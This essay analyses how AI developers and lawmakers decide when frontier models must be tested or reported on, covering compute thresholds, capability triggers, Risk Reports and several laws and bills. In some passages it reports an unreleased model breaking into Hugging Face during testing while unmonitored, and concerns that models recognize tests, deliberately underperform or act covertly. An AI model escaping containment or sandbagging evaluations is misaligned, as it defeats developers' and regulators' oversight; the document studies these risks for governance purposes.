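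The new testing rule covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI had not already addressed. It did not use a multiple of effective compute to decide which models to test. It included every frontier model the company planned to release and any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, even one that only OpenAI's staff would use. A major change to an existing model's features could also require new tests, as could a smaller update or a distilled model (one trained to imitate a larger model) if its abilities had increased unexpectedly.

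This closely matches the 2023 note, since a better algorithm can bring a model under the rule without an increase in scale. But OpenAI went further than its original argument supported. Because a compute threshold can miss some dangerous improvements, a company has reason to add other triggers, but not to remove compute from the list. A doubling of effective compute would still have been a useful trigger for testing a model that nobody had thought to worry about.

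The change matters most during training. The 2023 framework called for periodic tests of partly trained models, with the doubling rule as a minimum. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tests a model at a chosen point in development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, the company may not discover the ability until it tests the model before deployment, by which time staff may have been working with it for months.

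A similar weakness affects updates. OpenAI said that fine-tuned or distilled versions of a model below the "high" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there was reason to believe their capability had increased significantly. A large jump on a coding test would be an obvious reason, but a model might improve at a dangerous skill that routine tests don't cover. OpenAI partly acknowledged this problem when it described any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do, and promised to reassess its tests as techniques improved.

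### New rules for law and training in 2026

Compute became part of OpenAI's policies again in 2026, this time because of the law. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it was meeting new requirements in California and the European Union. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework applies to models that fall under those laws, so its scope depends partly on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI noted that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on these thresholds, so a model trained with too little compute to fall under the laws could still need testing under it.

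Under the governance framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model at least as safe as before. This review covers the report and doesn't guarantee new tests. Between full assessments, the company may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risks have changed.

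That summer, OpenAI found that its existing rules were not enough. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It described this as slowing "the pace of scaling", which is much closer to Anthropic's definition of scaling than to OpenAI's own in 2023.

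OpenAI's new monitoring rule applied to models at least as capable as one called Sol. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools. The rule would have covered a model as capable as Sol even if a more efficient algorithm had produced it with half the compute.

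A rule like this still fails if the company misjudges the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A compute count would not have depended on that judgment. A compute rule might not have caught the model either, but the incident is a good reason for a company to keep some triggers that go off even when nobody expects a problem.

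OpenAI has since moved toward requiring safety work at particular stages of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, and reviews each one before staff can use it and again before release.

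These reviews are useful because every new model has to pass through them, whether it improved through more compute or a better idea. They are less helpful when a model changes a lot within one stage, for example during a long training run. In that case, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and on any tests it chooses to run during the stage.

As of early December 2026, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest published version, and it still sets OpenAI's capability thresholds and testing scope. OpenAI applied it in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and concluded that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The Frontier Governance Framework also applies to models covered by the California and EU laws, and the newer requirements for containment, monitoring and review apply as well. The current testing scope has no equivalent of the 2023 doubling rule, so a twofold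 increase in effective compute does not by itself require OpenAI to run a test.

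## The case for testing by measured capability and by the calendar

Nine of the twelve policies in METR's December 2025 survey set out when to test, but in the passages METR quotes, only Anthropic's and Naver's mentioned compute. Two months later Anthropic dropped its compute multiple, as OpenAI had before it. Most developers now test a model before they release it, or when it seems more capable than its predecessors, and some also promise a review at fixed dates.

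These policies exist to catch changes in what models can do, and cheap automated tests can measure such changes directly. The tests can pick up gains from tools, fine-tuning and longer reasoning, which effective compute mostly leaves out. Fixed dates are a backstop for whatever the tests miss. A deadline applies whether or not anyone knows why a model has improved, and outsiders can check whether the company met it. To check a figure for effective compute, they would need confidential details of the training.

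A calendar rule still implies a multiple of effective compute, though. If effective compute grows by a factor of G per year, it grows by a factor of G^T between reviews T years apart. Anthropic's 2025 estimates of the yearly gains from compute, pretraining methods and post-training multiply to about 35. At that rate, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six, so a six-month rule allows more growth between reviews than the old fourfold rule did.

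The implied multiple also grows when progress speeds up. If the pace doubled, six months would bring as much improvement as a year does now, about 35-fold. A developer that tested at fixed multiples would have to test twice as often, while one that relied on dates alone would keep the same schedule. This is a good reason to pair the calendar with a trigger based on capability.

### Fewer and better tests

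In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three to six months of accumulated post-training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. The last round of tests before the change had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the extra time had improved them.

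This is a reasonable trade if rushed tests share the same flaws. If a team never has time to build good tools for the model it is testing, running the test twice as often won't reveal an ability that appears only with those tools, but a slower test might. The downside is that a model can improve for twice as long between tests.

The same revision changed what testers had to show. Under the 2023 policy, a model that stayed below a set score on tests chosen in advance needed no new safeguards. From October 2024, testers had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation,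 partly because new research could make such specific methods outdated.

Anthropic also split testing into two stages, starting with a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. As METR quotes the rule, this meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order some. So the compute multiple was already partly a way to express test results well before Anthropic removed it.

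### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic had a different problem. It could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly. Anthropic therefore couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

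Similarly, on 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed a threshold.

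Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. GovAI says this gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, which could mislead outsiders about the risk. Anthropic says that in practice, when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

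Version 3.0, published on 24 February, moved the emphasis from passing or failing a threshold to explaining the overall risk. Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The thresholds remain, and each report must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed them.

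Anthropic gave no separate reason in its announcement for dropping the fourfold trigger. A likely reason is that the trigger no longer addressed the main difficulty. If testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, repeating the same tests after another fourfold increase doesn't help much.

### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and actions up to a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. The report includes all publicly deployed models. It also includes models that only staff can use if Anthropic decides they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models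 in an earlier report. At a minimum, this applies to any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it decides that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, of the two kinds above, than any model it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days from that decision to publish the analysis.

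Comparing each new model with models already analyzed keeps small improvements from accumulating without an analysis. Suppose Anthropic analyzes one model, then releases a slightly better one without analyzing it, followed by a third that is slightly better again. It has to compare the third model with the first, so two modest improvements can add up to a significant one.

None of these triggers includes a multiple of compute. Outside the changelog, "effective scaleup" appears only in a footnote that explains what it would mean for AI progress to double in speed. The triggers are also rules about publishing, and they lead to tests only indirectly, because a Risk Report must present evidence about the capabilities of each model it covers, and Anthropic needs some evidence to judge whether a new model is significantly more capable.

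Anthropic has kept to the schedule so far. It published the first report with version 3.0 on 24 February and the second on 14 August, ten days before the six-month limit. The second report's coverage date was 15 July. If Anthropic had released a model on 16 July and judged it only a little better than its predecessors, the model would have come with a system card, the document about testing that Anthropic publishes with each new model. But it might not appear in a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, almost seven months later. At the growth rates above, the frontier would have advanced about eightfold in that time.

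Regular reports can also reveal problems unrelated to a new model. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A trigger based on compute or capability would not have prompted anyone to look for this eleven-month gap, because the filters could be missing without any change in the models' training or abilities.

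### How other developers decide when to test

Google DeepMind has made much the same change. Its first framework aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute. Version 3.0, from September 2025, which METR quotes, instead requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". To check for such changes, the company runs automated benchmarks, for example after a pretraining or post-training run.

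Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" as an earlier warning. According to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but has not yet reached a critical level. They serve part of the purpose of the old safety buffer, but define the distance to danger by what the model can do rather than by a ratio of compute. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, assesses a model against both tracked and critical levels.

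The table compares these rules with three others from METR's survey. Google DeepMind's row describes version 3.0.

| Developer | What sets off a test or report | Who decides | Compute in the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last report; release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
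| Google DeepMind | First external release; later versions with important new abilities or much better performance | The company, using its own evaluations | No |
| Microsoft | Set stages during and after pretraining and before deployment; at least every six months | Executive officers or their delegates | No |
| Amazon | Ongoing tests during training; before deployment and major updates | Senior leadership | No |
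| Naver | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Board or risk management committee | Yes, as an indicator of capability |

Microsoft's rule bases testing on the calendar, the stage of development and the model's capabilities. Microsoft runs a relatively light assessment at each stage and every six months, and a deeper one if the model shows frontier capabilities. The six-month assessment is specifically meant to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools.

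Smaller developers have found easier ways to decide when to test for dangerous capabilities. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to introduce a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding benchmark. G42, an Emirati technology company, compares its models with other companies'. If a G42 model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below a dangerous-capability threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on the other company having tested well and on the benchmarks tracking the dangerous capability.

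Rules from outside the companies now set reporting schedules too. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must update the report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. GovAI considers the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what these rules call for.

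### Who judges that a model is significantly more capable

In every row of the table, someone inside the company decides. Under version 3.4, Anthropic itself makes the judgment that obliges it to publish an extra analysis, and the policy does not define "significantly" with a number. The older phrase "notably more capable" at least came with a fourfold threshold. A company under commercial pressure could persuade itself that a new model was only a modest improvement, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

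GovAI raised a broader version of this worry about version 3.0. Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so for now it "will effectively be grading its own homework". External review is compulsory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have passed its threshold for automated AI research. Until July 2026, Anthropic also had to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it must show that report to at least 200 employees, and staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version.

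One reply is that the compute rule also left a lot to the company's judgment, such as how to weight the datasets. Another is that the calendar limits the damage from a bad judgment. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a public model is only slightly better, it still has to include the model in the next Risk Report.

Published reasoning also gives outsiders specific claims to dispute, and METR has done so twice. The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers had seen private material as well as the public text. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to change the public version in response.

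The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more favorable. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. That threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. So even a numerical threshold can leave well-informed people unsure whether a company has crossed it.

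These reviews are the best answer to the objection about discretion, but the policy did not oblige Anthropic to allow them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of Anthropic's board, has been able to demand external review since April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi pointed out that the Trust had not done so for the August report and said he would at minimum request a review next time. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the report without changing its conclusions.

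GovAI's overall view of version 3.0 started out rather negative and became more positive. Its main concern was that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. It also valued the coverage of internal models and noted that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have made more binding promises with little downside, such as requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain level of capability.

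I would judge the better reporting and the weaker consequences separately, because they do not cancel out. The public can learn from a Risk Report that a model is dangerous, but under the new policy that finding doesn't by itself stop the company from deploying it.

### Finding out after training

A trigger based on measured capability, unlike one based on planned compute, can't take effect until there is a model to test. By the time the tests are done, the weights already exist and could be stolen, and staff may already be using the model.

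Version 3.4 is more exposed to this objection than Anthropic's earlier policies, which required comparisons during pretraining in some circumstances. Its triggers start with deployment, inside or outside the company. For an internal model, the 30 days run from the date Anthropic decides that the risk is significantly greater, which could be some time after staff start using the model. The next Risk Report has to discuss how the company decided to deploy such models and whether those decisions still look reasonable, but it comes after the models are deployed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review process before internal deployment, so the publication rules are not the company's only check.

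Supporters of capability triggers can reply that developers can use compute to decide when to test a model, but have to run the tests to learn what it can do. Developers can also test capabilities before training ends. Microsoft runs its first assessment during pretraining, and Meta's policy provides for initial tests on a first checkpoint, a saved copy of a model still in training. Early testing answers much of the objection for companies that do it, though partly trained models are harder to test well.

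Forecasts can help too. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that benchmark results can confirm faster progress only after the research that caused it has been done. In a filing eight days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.

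A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Planned compute is much less open to interpretation than a forecast, though it is also much less informative about danger. A company that judges danger by capability could still use planned compute to schedule tests during a training run.

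### Abilities that the tests miss

The last objection is weak elicitation, which affects every testing policy but is worse when test results also decide whether further testing happens. Suppose quick tests detect 80% of dangerous jumps in ability, and full tests then confirm 80% of those. The developer catches 64% of the jumps. If something other than a test score triggered equally good full tests every time, the developer would catch 80%.

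METR found provisions on elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies. Magic and Naver, for example, set out when to test but have no such provision. The better policies are specific. Microsoft tries fine-tuning, optimized prompts, useful tools and several copies of a model working together, and aims to match the resources of a realistic attacker. The EU's Code of Practice requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with techniques to reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers.

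One reply to this objection is that testers can get better at elicitation. Another is that the testing schedule doesn't depend on elicitation, so a model with misleadingly low scores is still tested again within six months, perhaps with better tools. Better elicitation was the argument for giving testers more time in 2024, and that argument is stronger if they use the time to improve their methods rather than repeat the old tests.

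More time may not help if a model is hiding its abilities. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on whether the model recognized tests and deliberately underperformed. Anthropic's August report lists similar limitations in its assessment of misalignment, including that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes and might recognize tests more often. It also says that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If so, a model trained with far more compute than the last one deserves a closer look even when its scores on quick tests have barely moved. Version 3.4's triggers would not require that closer look before the next scheduled report.

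## The case for raw training compute as a first filter

A rule based on raw training compute would require a closer look at any model above the threshold, whatever its developer thought of it. This is a large part of its appeal to lawmakers. A company can decide which of its models deserve attention, but a law has to state in advance which companies it covers, and some of them would rather be left out.

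In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make a detailed case for using training compute, measured in FLOP, as a first filter. They concede that it is only a "very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that it is still the best available way to decide which models a regulator should examine. They say the regulator should then use other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need.

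### A number that outsiders can check

An Nvidia A100, a chip once widely used for training, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. A developer has to plan and pay for a run that large well ahead, so a regulator can require strong security from the first day, before there is a model to test.

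Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could make a model score badly on a benchmark without making it much less capable, but using less compute with the same training method generally produces a weaker model. Better methods let developers use less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress, not evasion. They add that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer had used without seeing the customer's data or model design. That helps less with a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centers.

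Finally, few organizations can afford this much compute. At 2024 rental prices, the two authors estimated that a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares most startups and university labs without an explicit exemption. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continued for a decade, a 10²⁶ run would cost less than $3 million.

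### What should follow from crossing the line

More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8 in a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. The link between capability and risk is loose partly because the harm a capable model can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

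Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only light requirements that a regulator can reverse. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold should notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine the safeguards. The developer might have to take a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the weights, but it should be able to drop any precautions that prove unnecessary.

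Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. That threshold determines when a platform must start this work, and isn't meant to mark the point at which the platform becomes dangerous.

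### What the filter lets through

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In her view, nobody can say with much confidence how risk depends on compute, and the link between them is shifting quickly.

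Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but had misjudged what thresholds are for and misdescribed the laws that use them. They are largely right about the purpose of thresholds, because a threshold that only decides which models to examine doesn't have to reduce risk by itself.

But calling the threshold a first filter answers the complaint that it catches too many models, and does little to answer the complaint that it catches too few. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and the model passes them. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, so later and better measurements can't correct the mistake. OpenAI's argument about better algorithms supports the complaint that the threshold catches too few models.

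A capable model can stay below a compute threshold in several ways, including distillation. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁵. The small model may have inherited much of the large one's ability, but a 10²⁶ threshold covers only the large one. This is hard to dismiss as ordinary progress, since a developer can choose to do it. The best remedy is probably for the law to cover distilled models explicitly, as New York's did at first.

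A second way is fine-tuning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that it typically uses less than 1% of pretraining compute, so it hardly changes the total. Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They propose that evaluators fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model when measuring its capabilities, and repeat the tests periodically. This is sensible for a model above the compute threshold, but it doesn't help with one that starts just below it and is never evaluated. The same gap arises with longer reasoning, which Hooker notes can change a model's risk without any further training.

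A fixed compute threshold gradually lets through more capable models as methods improve. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Caputo (2025) was more concerned. He explained that regulators could easily target large companies while progress came from pretraining, because scaling laws roughly predicted what each run would produce and governments could track the resources it used. He saw increasing evidence that this period was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would last.

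Updating the compute threshold is hard because there are good reasons to move it in either direction. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models of a certain size are safe is a reason to raise it, and so are cheaper chips, which would otherwise bring companies with few resources under the rules.

Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute and test results track risk better than raw training compute, but think both are too difficult to measure for a first filter. Anthropic's difficulty in choosing weights for its datasets supports this view, and a law that relied on such weights would invite disputes over them. As compute becomes less informative, Heim and Koessler would add other measures, such as capability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used.

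### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for a different kind of scope threshold, under which laws on frontier AI would cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

A law that covers companies because they spend a great deal on AI would close several of these loopholes at once. A company couldn't escape it by distilling a model or by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage. The same rules could cover its small models and those it keeps for its own staff.

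Compute and spending thresholds miss different companies. Suppose company A spends $3 billion on AI research and trains its best model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while company B spends $90 million and trains a single model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only B, and a spending threshold of $1 billion would cover only A. If the main worry is that better algorithms will make large runs unnecessary, A is more likely to produce a surprise in the near future, because companies usually find better algorithms through research on that scale. But once the methods spread, a small company could use them too, and a spending threshold would miss it.

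California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require new legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

Lawmakers have mostly combined the two approaches, using compute to decide whether a law applies, then revenue or spending to decide how much a company has to do.

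### How the current laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the text adopted in 2024, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can also amend the threshold without a new act of parliament. These powers answer Hooker's objection better than the threshold does, provided the Commission learns about such a model in time.

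California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) puts the threshold for a "large" frontier developer, which has additional duties, at $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded company with no product to sell could therefore train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP and have only the basic duties. As signed, the law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make the changes.

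New York's RAISE Act changed considerably before it took effect. The version signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that this version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. That provision would have covered many small models like the one in the distillation example above.

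New York's governor signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue. Under the amended definition, a frontier model is any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. A frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a major change to a model already in scope can bring new duties even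 if its training compute has not grown by any set multiple.

The laws also differ from Heim and Koessler's advice on what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and recounting every fine-tuned version would burden many more companies. But a recital in the EU Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. California's total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

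Counting later training matters more as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining stays well below California's threshold if fine-tuning adds 1%, even if that fine-tuning improves the model as much as five times the compute would have. If the developer instead spends another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Heim and Koessler's rule would not cover this second model. Counting later training therefore closes part of the gap, but only when the improvement uses a lot of compute.

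A compute count that includes the original training run could suggest that a startup has its own frontier model when it has spent very little to fine-tune another company's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a model made by fine-tuning a covered one would have needed at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of new compute to be covered itself. The bill would also have let a new state body set the main compute threshold from 2027, though a model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered.

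### Coverage in the congressional bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts companies by size over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

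All frontier developers would publish reports on new models. Large ones would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. Because a company must meet both tests, a lab that had spent $5 billion but earned almost nothing would not count as large. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended the tiers as a way to focus on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leave startups alone.

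| Law or bill | Compute line | Does later training count? | What else affects coverage or duties | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024 text) | 10²⁵ | Yes, before release | The Commission can designate smaller models; developers can contest the presumption | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 (as signed) | 10²⁶ | Yes | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature must act |
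| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | 10²⁶ | Not listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's 2025 comparison, which covers the earlier version | More duties above a revenue threshold | Changed by statute in March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 10²⁶ | Yes | More duties by revenue and AI spending | A regulator can raise it but not lower it |

The bill would require a Commerce Department official to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, but oddly would only let the official raise them. If the review found that the thresholds should be lower because algorithms had improved, the official would have to ask Congress for a new law.

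The July text also makes the compute threshold more than a first filter. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could not apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however dangerous it proved to be. Heim and Koessler's defense doesn't cover this use, because by the time the government considered such an order, it would have much better evidence of danger than a FLOP count.

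Representative Trahan has since revised the bill, and two more proposals have followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The article gives no compute threshold for any of the three proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes the SAFE AI Act as applying to "frontier" AI without defining the term. The definition will matter a great deal because a licensing system that misses a model loses much more oversight than a reporting rule that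 does, and one that covers too many models puts a much heavier burden on small companies.

In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for treating models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Cost estimates partly support him, since a training run of that size cost only about $7 million in 2024 and has probably become cheaper. But raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would also exempt efficient models made by the richest companies. A lower threshold, with a spending test for the more expensive duties, would protect startups and still cover those models.

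## How much progress comes from more efficient pretraining

The faster developers learn to train equally good models with less compute, the sooner a fixed limit such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP goes out of date. Recent estimates of the yearly saving range from about 1.6x to 60x. The true rate also determines how often a trigger based on effective compute goes off, and it bears on whether OpenAI was right to expect large gains without much more scale.

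### Fitting a scaling law with a term for time

The most widely cited figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered published results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law that lets newer models get more out of the same resources:

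L = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants. A newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more training data than it does, and a and b measure how fast this advantage grows. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) per year. If a were 0.4 and b were 0.6, the yearly gain would be about 2.7x.

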